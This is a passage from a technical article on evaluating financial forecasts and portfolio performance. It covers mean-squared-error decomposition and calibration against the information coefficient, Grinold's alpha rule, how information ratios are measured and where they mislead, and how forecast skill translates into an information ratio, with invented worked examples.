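*The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) gave the same three parts almost two decades before Murphy. Its scale term is $(1-\beta)^2 s_f^2$, where $\beta$ is the calibration slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts. Since $\beta = \rho s_y/s_f$, the two versions are equal. A slope below one means that the forecasts vary too much, and a slope above one means that they vary too little.

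One set of business forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied, for US gross national product from 1953 to 1963, had a squared correlation of 0.995 with the outcomes. The regression of outcomes on forecasts had a slope of 0.925, meaning the forecasts varied slightly too much, and this accounted for 55% of their squared error. Mincer and Zarnowitz warned that the squared correlation isn't a generally useful measure of accuracy, because it describes how the forecasts would perform after a linear correction. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) similarly treats it as a measure of potential rather than actual skill.

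### The break-even scale

GNP forecasts have correlations near 1 with actual GNP because the economy grows along a trend. For stock returns, a correlation of 0.05 is respectable, and at that level it is very easy to make forecasts that vary too much. Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of 10%, the IC is 0.05 and the average forecast equals the average return. To minimize MSE, the forecasts should have a standard deviation of 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%.

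| Standard deviation of forecasts | Calibration slope | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 100 | 0 |
| 0.25% | 2 | 99.81 | 0.19% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 99.75 | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 102 | −2% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 120 | −20% |

Every row except the first has the same IC, ranking of stocks and long-short portfolio. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 2% vary four times too much, even though returns vary by 10%, and their MSE is higher than that of predicting the average return for every stock.

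The break-even point follows from the first version of the identity. With no error in level, forecasts beat the constant forecast if $s_f^2 - 2\rho s_f s_y$ is negative, which for a positive correlation means

$$s_f < 2\rho s_y.$$

At the break-even point, the calibration slope is one half. Any unbiased forecast with a slope between zero and one half therefore has a positive IC and a negative R². Several published studies have found that such forecasts can still make money in a portfolio.

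An error in level can have the same effect. If every forecast in the best row of the table were half a percentage point too high, the level term would add 0.25 to the MSE and cancel the entire gain.

The penalties for timidity and boldness are far from symmetrical. A forecaster with an IC of 0.05 who is too timid gives up at most an R² of 0.25%, while one who is too bold can lose any amount. Choosing models by MSE therefore tends to favour cautious ones, including some with little or no skill. Compare three unbiased models for the same returns:

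| Model | IC | Standard deviation of forecasts | MSE | MSE after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.05 | 2% | 102 | 99.75 |
| Cautious | 0.02 | 0.2% | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| Cautious and wrong | −0.05 | 0.1% | 100.11 | 99.75 |

The bold model has the worst MSE of the three, worse even than the model that tends to rank stocks backwards. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, the top tenth of stocks by the bold model's forecasts should beat the bottom tenth by about 1.75%, compared with about 0.7% for the cautious model. The backward-ranking model's top tenth should trail its bottom tenth by about 1.75%. An investor who only needs a ranking should choose the bold model.

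The last column can mislead, because the third model ties with the first only after the best rescaling multiplies its forecasts by −5, which reverses their signs. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the outcome is a signal plus noise, each with a variance of 1. Forecasting the signal gives an MSE of 1, always forecasting zero gives 2, and forecasting the signal with its sign reversed gives 5. After recalibration with hindsight, the signal and its reverse are equally good forecasts.

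### When the measures agree

If two models are both unbiased and both have a calibration slope of one, the level and scale terms are zero and

$$MSE = (1-\rho^2)s_y^2, \qquad R^2 = \rho^2.$$

If two models are calibrated, the one with the higher IC also has the lower MSE. Regressing returns on a calibrated model's forecasts gives a slope of one, which means that $s_f = \rho s_y$, so the forecasts of the model with the higher IC also vary more.

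The rankings also agree if all the models' forecasts have the same average and standard deviation, whether or not these are right. The MSE is then a constant minus $2\rho s_f s_y$. An analyst who standardizes every model's forecasts before comparing them will get the same ranking from the MSE as from the IC, although the MSE values themselves will mean little.

In general, $R^2$ can't exceed $\rho^2$. An $R^2$ of 0.5% therefore implies a correlation of at least 0.07, but a forecast with a correlation of 0.07 can have any $R^2$ up to 0.5%, including negative values. The bound is only approximate when the benchmark is a forecast of zero, because the average return is rarely exactly zero. Peng and Wang's fitted constant removes the scale term, so their average $R^2$ values correspond to pooled correlations of roughly 0.03 to 0.06.

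Calibration by itself is no sign of skill, since a constant forecast equal to the average return is perfectly calibrated. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, separate the two qualities by writing a forecaster's average score as

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

For squared error and a linear recalibration, miscalibration is the sum of the level and scale terms, discrimination is $\rho^2 s_y^2$ and uncertainty is $s_y^2$. One study compared daily forecasts of the variance of S&P 500 futures returns from 2008 to 2022, using an error measure designed for variances. A model based on intraday prices had an average score of 1.775, against 2.522 for GARCH, a standard model (lower is better). A calibration test rejected the intraday model but not GARCH. The intraday model still scored better because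 its higher discrimination, 6.732 against 5.951, more than made up for its miscalibration of 0.034, against zero for GARCH.

Variance is much easier to forecast than returns, so discrimination far outweighed miscalibration in this case. For stock returns, the discrimination term is a fraction of one percent of the uncertainty term, so the miscalibration from an ordinary scale error can outweigh it.

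### Rescaling forecasts

A forecaster can try to remove the first two terms by replacing each forecast $f$ with $a + bf$. The level term disappears if $a$ makes the averages match, and the scale term disappears if $b$ is the calibration slope $\rho s_y/s_f$. The result is

$$f^* = \bar y + \rho\, s_y\, z, \qquad z = \frac{f-\bar f}{s_f},$$

which is the average return plus the earlier expression $IC \times \sigma \times z$. For the five returns, $b$ is 1/3 for the second forecaster and −20 for the third, and both end up with an MSE of zero.

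That calculation used the returns being forecast, which nobody has in time. In practice the forecaster has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from earlier data and hope that they persist. Fortunately the scale doesn't need to be very precise. If the forecasts end up $m$ times as widely spread as they should be, then

$$R^2 = \rho^2\, m(2-m).$$

Being 50% too bold or 50% too timid costs a quarter of the achievable R². Being twice too bold costs all of it.

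### Grinold's rule

Portfolio managers know the rescaling formula from a 1994 article by Richard Grinold, whose title states the rule: "Alpha is Volatility Times IC Times Score". For stock $i$,

$$\alpha_i = IC \times \sigma_i \times z_i.$$

Alpha is the expected value of the part of a stock's return that is unrelated to the benchmark, $\sigma_i$ is the volatility of that part, and the score $z_i$ is the standardized forecast. With an IC of 0.05 and a score of 1.5, alpha is 1.5% for a stock with a volatility of 20% and 2.25% for one with a volatility of 30%.

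*Converting Scores into Alphas* (Gleiser and McKenna, 2010), a guide from the risk-model company MSCI Barra, shows how a manager might use the rule. Analysts rate 211 stocks from 0 to 4, based on the quality of each company and the price of its shares. These ratings aren't returns, so they can't be used directly in an optimiser, software that chooses portfolio weights by balancing expected return against risk. According to the guide, the optimiser may ignore the analysts' views if the ratings aren't converted. Costco and Walmart both score 4, but their alphas after conversion differ slightly because their volatilities differ.

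The IC in the formula is a guess about the future, and guessing too high increases the squared error. Gleiser and McKenna write that many managers regard an IC of 0.05 as good and 0.10 as very good. A manager whose true IC is 0.05 but who enters 0.10 makes every alpha twice as large as it should be, and the squared error is then the same as if every alpha were zero.

MencheroPAC's *FLAM Slide Deck* (2015) points out that the rule is circular, because computing the alphas requires an IC and computing an IC requires alphas. It resolves this by treating the IC as a constant. Multiplying forecasts by a constant doesn't change their IC, so the analyst can measure the IC using $\sigma_i z_i$ and then multiply $\sigma_i z_i$ by it to get the alphas.

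Edward Qian and Ronald Hua raise a more basic objection in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*. They accept the rule for a linear model that forecasts one asset over time, but say it isn't theoretically valid for scores standardized across stocks. The difference comes from $s_y$ in the rescaling formula. If the data are one stock's history, $s_y$ is that stock's own volatility, and the formula is Grinold's rule. If the data are a cross-section, $s_y$ is the spread of returns across all the stocks, which is the same for every stock. For example, two stocks might both have a score of 1 but volatilities of 5% and 20%, on a date when the spread of returns across stocks is 10%. With an IC of 0.05, the cross-sectional formula gives both an expected return of 0.5% above the average, while Grinold's rule gives 0.25% for the first and 1% for the second.

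Grinold's rule can be justified in a cross-section if a given score predicts the same number of standard deviations of return for every stock. If a given score instead predicts the same percentage return for every stock, the rule makes the forecasts for volatile stocks too large. An analyst can test the first condition by dividing each return by the stock's volatility before computing the IC, then checking whether the IC is similar for calm and volatile stocks. Qian and Hua make no assumption about individual stocks' expected returns, so they don't have to choose between the two cases.

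### Absolute error

The MAE has no exact decomposition of this kind, but when errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, it is about 0.8 times the RMSE and so ranks models in the same order as the MSE. In the example with an IC of 0.05, the MAE is 7.97% with the ideal scale, 7.98% for a constant forecast, and 8.06% when the forecasts have a standard deviation of 2%.

Without normality, the best scale for the forecasts can be quite different under MSE and MAE. The example used earlier to compare Pearson and rank correlations had returns of 30%, −3%, −2%, −1% and 0%. Suppose the forecasts are $c$ times 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the forecaster can choose $c$. The MSE is lowest at $c = 5.8$, where it is 115.5, compared with 182.8 for forecasts of zero. The same forecasts raise the MAE from 7.2 to 9.1. The MAE is lowest for any $c$ between 0 and 1, because the best $c$ is a weighted median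 of the ratios of returns to unscaled forecasts. That median would be the same if the 30% return were 10%.

Mayer and Yang (2024) found in *Potential root mean square error skill score* that, for solar power forecasts, this difference is partly a matter of calibration. They used a year of day-ahead forecasts from 32,400 versions of a model, and no version was best on both RMSE and MAE. The version with the lowest RMSE reduced it by 36.1% relative to a naive forecast, while the version with the lowest MAE reduced RMSE by only 33.7%. They also computed the RMSE that each version would have after the best linear rescaling, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s_y$. The reductions were then 36.4% and 36.1%, so the two versions contained almost the same information. Some badly biased versions also scored well on this measure, so Mayer and Yang call it "potential" skill.

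### Averages over many dates

The identity applies to any set of forecasts, but only if $\rho$ and the standard deviations come from that same set. The usual IC, being an average over dates, can't simply be inserted into a formula for the overall MSE. If each date has the same number of stocks, and the analyst subtracts each date's averages first, the overall MSE is the average over dates of

$$s_{f,t}^2 + s_{y,t}^2 - 2\rho_t s_{f,t} s_{y,t}.$$

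A date on which returns are widely spread has more influence on the MSE, while the average IC gives every date equal weight. Suppose that the standard deviation of returns across stocks is 5% in a calm month and 20% in a turbulent one, that the ICs are 0.10 and −0.04, and that the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5% in both months. The average IC is +0.03, but the MSE is 212.9, compared with 212.5 for a forecast of zero. Multiplying the forecasts by any positive number would not bring the MSE below 212.5.

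In this example, the MSE is the better guide for an investor who takes positions in proportion to the forecasts, because the loss in the turbulent month would exceed the gain in the calm one. The average IC is more informative for an investor who cut positions to a quarter in the turbulent month, because that investor would have made money overall.

When the IC changes over time, refitting the calibration slope to each month's returns after the fact overstates the R² an investor could have achieved. Suppose the two standard deviations stay constant, and the monthly IC averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A forecaster who has to use the same multiplier every month can achieve an R² of at most 0.03², or 0.09%. An analyst who refits the slope each month will report roughly the average of the squared monthly ICs, which is 0.03² + 0.10², or 1.09%, about twelve times as much.

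### The case for error measures

Even if a linear rescaling can repair the scale, correlation may not be enough for choosing between models. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) examine the Gini score, which insurers use to judge how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk customers. They prove that the score weights errors in a way that depends on the model being judged, so different models are in effect judged by different criteria. They recommend choosing models by squared error or a similar measure. Their results assume outcomes that are never negative, such as insurance claims, and don't cover the IC. But the IC has a comparable feature, because it divides the covariance between a model's forecasts and returns by the spread of those forecasts.

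For investors the practical argument is stronger. Consider an investor who weighs expected return against variance, with $\lambda$ measuring the dislike of risk. For a stock with a forecast $f$ and volatility $\sigma$, this investor takes a position of $f/(\lambda\sigma^2)$. If the true expected return is $\mu$, the expected benefit after allowing for risk is

$$\frac{\mu^2-(f-\mu)^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2}.$$

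The loss from a poor forecast is proportional to its squared distance from the true expected return, the part of the MSE that the forecaster can control. If every forecast is twice the true expected return, the benefit is zero, the same break-even point as before. At four times the true value, the investor still earns a positive average return but would be much better off holding nothing.

This result supports squared error only for investors who take forecasts at face value. Many funds instead set a risk target and scale the whole portfolio to meet it. Doubling every forecast then has no effect, so Qian and Hua's formula for a portfolio's return contains the IC but not the spread of the forecasts. The formula for the investor's loss also covers only one stock at a time. With many stocks, an error matters more for a less volatile stock, and its effect also depends on how the stocks move together.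 In the *Journal of Forecasting*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke derive an error measure that accounts for risk across several assets, and show that the ordinary RMSE is a special case under quite restrictive assumptions.

Even a fund with a risk target needs correctly scaled forecasts to decide whether a trade is worth its cost. Suppose buying and later selling a stock costs 0.4% in total, and calibrated forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5%. If the forecasts are normally distributed, about 21% of stocks have an expected gain large enough to cover the cost. If the forecasts are four times too large, about 42% of stocks appear to have such a gain. About half of the trades would then lose money on average, although the IC is the same in both cases.

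Scale also matters when an investor combines models. Suppose one model has an IC of 0.05 and forecasts with the ideal standard deviation of 0.5%. Another has an IC of 0.02 and forecasts with a standard deviation of 4%, and the two sets of forecasts are uncorrelated. If the investor adds them together, the second model dominates and the sum has an IC of 0.026, about half that of the better model. Standardizing both sets before adding them gives 0.049, still slightly worse than the better model alone. If the investor first rescales each set to a calibration slope of one, the sum has an IC of 0.054.

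## What the information ratio measures

The information ratio (IR) measures a portfolio's performance against a benchmark, usually a market index that the investor could have bought cheaply instead. The active return in a period is the portfolio's return minus the benchmark's, and the tracking error is the standard deviation of the active returns. For portfolio returns $r_{P,t}$ and benchmark returns $r_{B,t}$,

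$$a_t = r_{P,t}-r_{B,t}, \qquad IR = \frac{\bar a}{s_a},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average active return and $s_a$ is the tracking error.

The IC measures only the forecasts, while the IR also reflects the rules, constraints and costs of turning them into a portfolio, so two managers with identical forecasts can have different IRs. Suppose one trades every month, earns an active return of 2% a year before costs and spends 1.2% on trading. The other trades every quarter on older forecasts, earns 1.6% and spends 0.4%. If both have a tracking error of 4%, their IRs after costs are 0.2 and 0.3. CFA Institute points out that investment policy or regulation, rather than the manager, can dictate how much active risk the manager takes and how closely the portfolio follows the forecasts.

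Costs matter even when they are very low. Doskeland and Sjuve (2025) evaluated the active management of Norway's oil fund for the Norwegian government. They found that the fund's active return since 1998 averaged 0.27% a year before costs and 0.19% after. Costs hardly affect the tracking error, so they must have reduced the IR by about 30%.

### Calculating the ratio

Here are six months of invented returns:

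| Month | Portfolio | Benchmark | Active return |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −1.8% | −1.5% | −0.3% |
| February | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| March | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| April | −0.6% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| May | −1.8% | −1.5% | −0.3% |
| June | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The average active return is 0.1% and the tracking error is 0.4%, so the monthly IR is 0.25. Analysts annualize it as they would a Sharpe ratio, multiplying by √12 to get 0.87.

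There are other ways to annualize. Goodwin (1998), in *The Information Ratio*, compared four and argued that the simplest form of the ratio is the most useful to investors. Blatt (2004), in *An In-Depth Look at the Information Ratio*, instead compounded three annual returns of a Meridian fund and found that it beat its benchmark by 4.38% a year. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the three annual differences, 8.10%, gave a ratio of 0.54, but three differences give only a very rough estimate of risk.

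If active returns follow a normal distribution, the IR also gives the probability of beating the benchmark in a single year. This probability is 69% for an IR of 0.5 and 84% for an IR of 1.

An investor who finds a fund too risky can put half the money in the benchmark. This halves both the active return and the tracking error and leaves the IR unchanged. Kahn (2018), in *The Future of Investment Management*, uses this property to explain why investors with different attitudes to risk should agree on the best manager. Suppose an investor values a fund at

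$$IR\cdot\omega - \lambda\omega^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the active risk and $\lambda$ is the investor's dislike of it. The best amount of risk is $IR/(2\lambda)$, and the value at that point is $IR^2/(4\lambda)$. A cautious investor will put less money with the manager than a bold one, but both gain most from the manager with the highest IR, and doubling the IR quadruples the gain. The argument assumes that positions can grow freely. A fund that can't sell short can't underweight a stock by more than its share of the index, so its IR tends to fall as it takes more risk.

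The ratio described so far is the realised one, calculated from past returns. When planning a portfolio, a manager instead calculates an expected ratio by dividing the forecast active return by the forecast tracking error. Blatt, citing Goodwin, calls the expected ratio a rough upper bound for the realised one. Part of the gap arises because risk models can understate active risk by overlooking how much the IC varies over time, as Qian and Hua showed in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*. If a manager expects an active return of 2% and a tracking error of 3%, the expected IR is 0.67. If the active return is 2% as forecast but the tracking error is 4%, the realised IR is 0.5.

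### The Sharpe ratio and the appraisal ratio

The IR equals the Sharpe ratio when the benchmark is cash. The two are normally equal for the long-short portfolios in academic studies, but they can differ greatly for a fund that holds stocks. For example, a fund that loses 18% in a year when its index loses 20% has a positive active return but a negative return over cash.

In the table of monthly returns, every active return is exactly one fifth of that month's benchmark return, because the manager chose no stocks and only borrowed 20% of the fund's value, at zero interest, to buy more of the index. An IR of 0.87 would put this manager well inside the top quarter of managers by the usual rules of thumb.

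More generally, let a portfolio hold $\beta$ times the benchmark and borrow or lend the rest at the risk-free rate $r_f$. Its active return is

$$r_P - r_B = (\beta-1)(r_B-r_f).$$

The factor $\beta-1$ cancels out of the ratio except for its sign, so the IR equals the benchmark's Sharpe ratio for any $\beta$ above 1 and the negative of it for any $\beta$ below 1. A fund with 101% of its money in the index therefore has the same IR as one with 150%, before costs. This kind of borrowing does not change the Sharpe ratio. In the table it is 0.87 for both the benchmark and the portfolio, as it should be, because the manager added nothing.

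The appraisal ratio removes the benchmark exposure. The analyst regresses the portfolio's return on the benchmark's, both measured above the risk-free rate,

$$r_{P,t}-r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta(r_{B,t}-r_{f,t}) + \varepsilon_t,$$

and divides $\alpha$ by the standard deviation of the residual $\varepsilon_t$. *How Sharp Is the Sharpe Ratio* (2016), which credits the ratio to Treynor and Black's 1973 work, warns that people often describe $\alpha$ wrongly as the return above the benchmark. It is the return above what the portfolio's exposure to the benchmark would have earned.

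Two hypothetical funds share a benchmark that returns 6% a year more than cash with a volatility of 15%, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Both have a residual risk of 2%.

| Fund | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Active return | Tracking error | IR | Appraisal ratio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.2 | −0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.38 |
| Defensive | 0.8 | 1.0% | −0.2% | 3.6% | −0.06 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

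The aggressive manager has the better IR despite choosing stocks badly. The defensive manager chose well but trailed the index because the fund had too little exposure to a rising market. An investor who can borrow and sell the index short could combine the defensive fund with the index to reach a Sharpe ratio of $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.5^2}$, or 0.64. This is because the squares of the benchmark's Sharpe ratio and the fund's appraisal ratio add up to the square of the combined portfolio's Sharpe ratio.

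It isn't always clear which version a published IR is. Kahn uses the name "information ratio" for the residual version. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, says that the active version is more common and that the two can give very different results. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, avoids the confusion in *Factor and risk adjusted return 2025* (2025) by reporting the information ratio and the appraisal ratio separately. Blatt prefers to fix $\beta$ at 1, arguing that a well-chosen benchmark already has about the same market risk as the portfolio. That seems reasonable when the match is close, but the two funds in the table show how much the IR can depend on that match.

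### What counts as a good ratio

The best-known rule of thumb, from Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn's textbook, is that an IR of 0.5 is good, 0.75 is very good and 1.0 is exceptional. In their typical distribution of IRs before expenses, the median is zero, the 75th percentile is 0.5 and the 90th percentile is 1.0.

Kahn compares these figures with results for US funds from 2003 to 2007, measured against a mix of indexes that matched each fund's style:

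| Type of fund | Number | Median IR | Top quarter starts at | Top tenth starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity mutual funds | 338 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Institutional equity, long-only | 1,679 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Institutional equity, long-short | 56 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Fixed income | 537 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

These figures are close to the rule, but they cover only five years, and luck strongly affects an IR over such a short period. Goodwin looked at ten years and, according to Kidd, found that very few long-only managers could sustain an IR of 0.5, even among those who consistently beat their benchmarks. Kidd puts the professional consensus for a superior IR at only 0.2 or 0.3.

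Later results for mutual funds are worse. Mauboussin and Callahan (2020), in *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion*, calculated the IRs of 1,880 US equity funds over the three years to March 2020. The average was −0.20, though the top quarter averaged 0.87. They suggest that a long-term IR of 0.10 is good and 0.50 is excellent. Fees probably explain much of the negative average. For a fund with a tracking error of 5%, fees and costs of 1% a year lower the IR by 0.2.

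Bond funds appear to do far better. Selouan's *The power of information ratio (IR) in active management* examined three-year IRs for US "core-plus" funds, which hold mainly high-quality bonds but may add riskier ones. All the funds used the Bloomberg US Aggregate Index as their benchmark. About 74% had an IR above 0.5 and 47% had one above 1.0, so nearly half of the managers were exceptional by Grinold and Kahn's standard.

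### Convenient benchmarks

Selouan, who works for the asset manager State Street, suggests that bonds offer active managers better opportunities than stocks, but writes that many core-plus managers have relied on high-yield bonds for their extra return. These bonds are issued by companies with weak credit ratings, and they normally pay more than the benchmark's bonds because they are more likely to default. Suppose they return 3% a year more than the benchmark, and the difference has a volatility of 8%. A fund that always holds 10% of its money in a high-yield index and the rest in the benchmark has an active return of 0.3%, a tracking error of 0.8% and an IR of 0.375. This takes no more skill than borrowing to buy the index. Some core-plus managers surely have skill, but a comparison with the Aggregate index alone can't distinguish skill from a steady holding of riskier bonds.

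A similar problem affects the largest institutions. Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse (2021), in *Asset Managers*, studied institutional accounts from 2000 to 2012, using data on $18 trillion of assets. The accounts beat their benchmarks by 0.75% a year before fees and 0.31% after. They estimate that this outperformance came from factor exposures, meaning that the managers held more of the kinds of assets that did well. Even so, the institutions would not have earned higher Sharpe ratios by holding the most efficient mix of the index funds and institutional mutual funds then available.

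The IR can differ even between similar benchmark indexes. Kidd reports Goodwin's finding that managers measured against the S&P 500 had lower IRs than those measured against the Russell 1000, another index of large US companies. The choice of index does not affect a cross-sectional IC.

One remedy is to measure the same portfolio in several ways. Doskeland and Sjuve (2026) evaluate the Norwegian fund by starting with its plain active return. They then adjust that return for the fund's exposure to its benchmark and, separately, for five stock market factors and two bond market factors. If the active return remains after each adjustment, it is much more likely to reflect good choices of individual securities.

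### Negative active returns

When a portfolio trails its benchmark, taking more risk makes the IR look better:

| Fund | Active return | Tracking error | IR | Modified IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2% | 2% | −1.0 | −4 |
| B | −3% | 6% | −0.5 | −18 |
| C | −0.5% | 9% | −0.06 | −4.5 |

Fund B lost more than fund A and took three times the risk, yet it has the higher IR. Israelsen (2005), in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio*, proposed changing the denominator. Magiera (2010), in *Refining the Sharpe Ratio (Digest Summary)*, describes the method for the Sharpe ratio, and for the IR it becomes

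$$IR^{mod} = \frac{\bar a}{s_a^{\,\bar a/|\bar a|}}.$$

The exponent is 1 when the active return is positive, which gives the ordinary IR, and −1 when it is negative, which multiplies the active return by the tracking error instead of dividing. The modified ratio ranks A above B, but it also ranks A above C, even though C underperformed by only a quarter as much. Its value also has no clear meaning on its own, because for funds with negative active returns it is in squared percentage points.

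The ordinary negative IR is still useful as evidence about a manager. Fund B's loss is half its tracking error, which could easily be bad luck, but fund A's loss is as large as its tracking error, which is harder to attribute to luck. According to SWFI's *Norway SWF Reveals 47 Billion NOK in Excess Return from Fund Managers*, an external manager for Norway's fund faced an immediate review if the manager's IR since the start of the mandate fell below −1.5.

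### Skewed and autocorrelated returns

Constable and Armitage (2006) point out in *Information Ratios and Batting Averages* that the IR contains no information about higher moments, the features of a distribution beyond its mean and variance, such as skewness. In an example from Mauboussin and Callahan, a manager with 50 independent investments can reach an IR of about 0.3 either by being right 80% of the time with gains 0.3 times the size of losses, or by being right 30% of the time with gains 2.6 times the size of losses.

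The first pattern is dangerous when losses are so rare that the record may not contain any. Suppose a manager holds the index and also sells insurance against a market crash. In ordinary months the insurance adds 0.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4%, for an annual IR of 1.73. About once in ten years a crash costs the fund 24%, which wipes out the gains of the other 119 months. The insurance adds nothing in the long run, but a five-year record has a 60% chance of containing no crash and showing a very high IR. If the record contains one crash, the IR is about −0.2, the same as the average for the mutual funds Mauboussin and Callahan studied.

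Annualizing by √12 also fails if active returns are autocorrelated, meaning that one month's return helps to predict the next. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between active returns $k$ months apart, the annual tracking error is

$$s_{year} = s_{month}\sqrt{12+2\sum_{k=1}^{11}(12-k)\rho_k}.$$

With no autocorrelation, this is the usual √12 rule. If instead $\rho_1$ is 0.3 and each later correlation is 0.3 times the one before, the quantity under the root is 21.1, and the annual IR in the six-month example would be 0.65 instead of 0.87. Positive autocorrelation is often found in assets that rarely trade, because their reported prices adjust slowly and make returns look smoother than they are. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) found that autocorrelation could cause a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio to be overstated by as much as 65%.

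The bias can also go the other way. If a fund's prices react to market news later than the benchmark's, the fund falls behind in one period and catches up in the next, so its short-term tracking error overstates the long-term risk. Kinlaw, Kritzman and Turkington (2015), in *The Divergence of High- and Low-Frequency Estimation*, documented how such delayed correlations affect mutual funds' IRs. LeCompte, in *Sensitivity of Risk Adjustment to Measurement Interval*, reports from an earlier version of their study that 44% of the funds changed decile when the IR was calculated from three-year instead of monthly returns. Some of that movement is probably noise, since few funds have a history long enough to contain many separate three-year periods.

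## How forecast skill becomes an information ratio

Suppose a manager forecasts 500 stocks every month with an average IC of 0.03 and can act on the forecasts without constraints or trading costs. The best-known formula in active management gives this manager an annual IR of 2.3. But if the monthly IC has a standard deviation of 0.10, the IR is only 1.04. Edward Qian and Ronald Hua explain the gap in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*. A month's active return is proportional to that month's IC, so the active return varies when the IC does.

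### One month's active return

Qian and Hua consider an investor who weighs expected return against variance and removes all exposure to the market, to industries and to other common risk factors. This leaves each stock's specific return $r_i$, the part that the common factors don't explain, which has volatility $\sigma_i$. The risk model, the software that estimates the portfolio's risk, treats these specific returns as uncorrelated. If $f_i$ is the forecast of $r_i$ and $\lambda$ is again the investor's dislike of risk, the best position is the same as in the earlier case of a single stock:

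$$w_i = \frac{f_i}{\lambda\sigma_i^2} = \frac{F_i}{\lambda\sigma_i}, \qquad F_i = \frac{f_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $F_i$ is the risk-adjusted forecast. (Qian and Hua first adjust the forecasts so that the long and short positions cancel out.) The active return is the sum of each position times the return that followed. Writing $R_i = r_i/\sigma_i$ for the risk-adjusted return,

$$a = \sum_i w_i r_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i F_i R_i.$$

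If $F$ and $R$ both average zero across the $N$ stocks, the last sum is $N$ times their covariance. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so

$$a = \frac{N}{\lambda}\, IC\, s_F\, s_R.$$

The IC in this formula is the correlation between risk-adjusted forecasts and risk-adjusted returns, and $s_F$ and $s_R$ are their standard deviations across stocks. The tracking error that the risk model predicts for the same portfolio is

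$$\omega = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2} = \frac{\sqrt N}{\lambda}\, s_F.$$

Substituting this removes both $\lambda$ and $s_F$:

$$a = IC \times \sqrt N \times \omega \times s_R.$$

An invented month with four stocks shows the formula at work:

| Stock | Specific risk | Risk-adjusted forecast | Position | Return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | +1 | +20% | +6% | +1.2% |
| B | 5% | −1 | −20% | +2% | −0.4% |
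| C | 10% | +1 | +10% | −4% | −0.4% |
| D | 10% | −1 | −10% | −12% | +1.2% |

The active return is 1.6%. Positions in the riskier stocks are half as large, so all four positions have a risk of 1% and the predicted tracking error is √4 × 1% = 2%. The risk-adjusted returns are 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2, which have a standard deviation of 0.894 and a correlation of 0.447 with the forecasts. The formula gives 0.447 × 2 × 2% × 0.894, which is also 1.6%.

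The last factor, $s_R$, measures how much risk-adjusted returns differed across stocks that month. If all stocks earn the same risk-adjusted return, even a perfect ranking makes no money. When the risk model estimates each stock's volatility well, $s_R$ is close to 1.

The formula requires the correlation between returns and the positions the investor actually holds. Nunes (2026), in *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence*, warns that an IC computed from the research signal no longer determines the profit once constraints or an optimiser have changed the positions. A rank IC doesn't generally satisfy the formula either, because ranking the returns discards their size. In the earlier five-stock example, the rank IC was zero but the portfolio made money.

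### From one month to many

Suppose the number of stocks, the predicted tracking error and $s_R$ stay the same every month. Then the average active return is $\overline{IC}\,\sqrt N\,\omega\, s_R$, and its standard deviation is $std(IC)\,\sqrt N\,\omega\, s_R$. Dividing one by the other leaves

$$IR = \frac{\overline{IC}}{std(IC)},$$

which is the ICIR. An analyst can therefore estimate the IR of a portfolio without building it, provided the portfolio would follow the forecasts closely.

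In practice $s_R$ varies a little, and it matters whether the forecasts do well in months when stocks' returns are far apart. Qian and Hua add a term for this:

$$IR \approx \frac{\overline{IC}}{std(IC)} + corr(IC, s_R)\,\frac{std(s_R)}{\bar s_R}.$$

In their quarterly data, $s_R$ averaged about 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If a signal tends to fail when returns are widely spread, so that its IC has a correlation of −0.4 with $s_R$, the quarterly IR falls by 0.06 and the annual IR by 0.12. That loss is only 6% of an annual ICIR of 2, but 30% of an ICIR of 0.4.

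### The fundamental law of active management

In 1989, fifteen years before Qian and Hua's paper, Richard Grinold published a simpler formula:

$$IR = IC\times\sqrt{BR}.$$

$BR$ is the breadth, the number of independent forecasts that the manager acts on. Grinold called the formula the fundamental law of active management. Under this law, a very small edge can be valuable if the manager uses it often enough, because the errors on many independent bets largely cancel out.

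Grinold's law is a special case of the ICIR. Suppose that the manager's true skill never changes. The IC measured each month will still vary by luck, since each month contains only $N$ stocks. For independent stocks and a true correlation near zero, the standard deviation of the measured correlation is about $1/\sqrt N$. The ICIR is then

$$\frac{IC}{1/\sqrt N} = IC\,\sqrt N.$$

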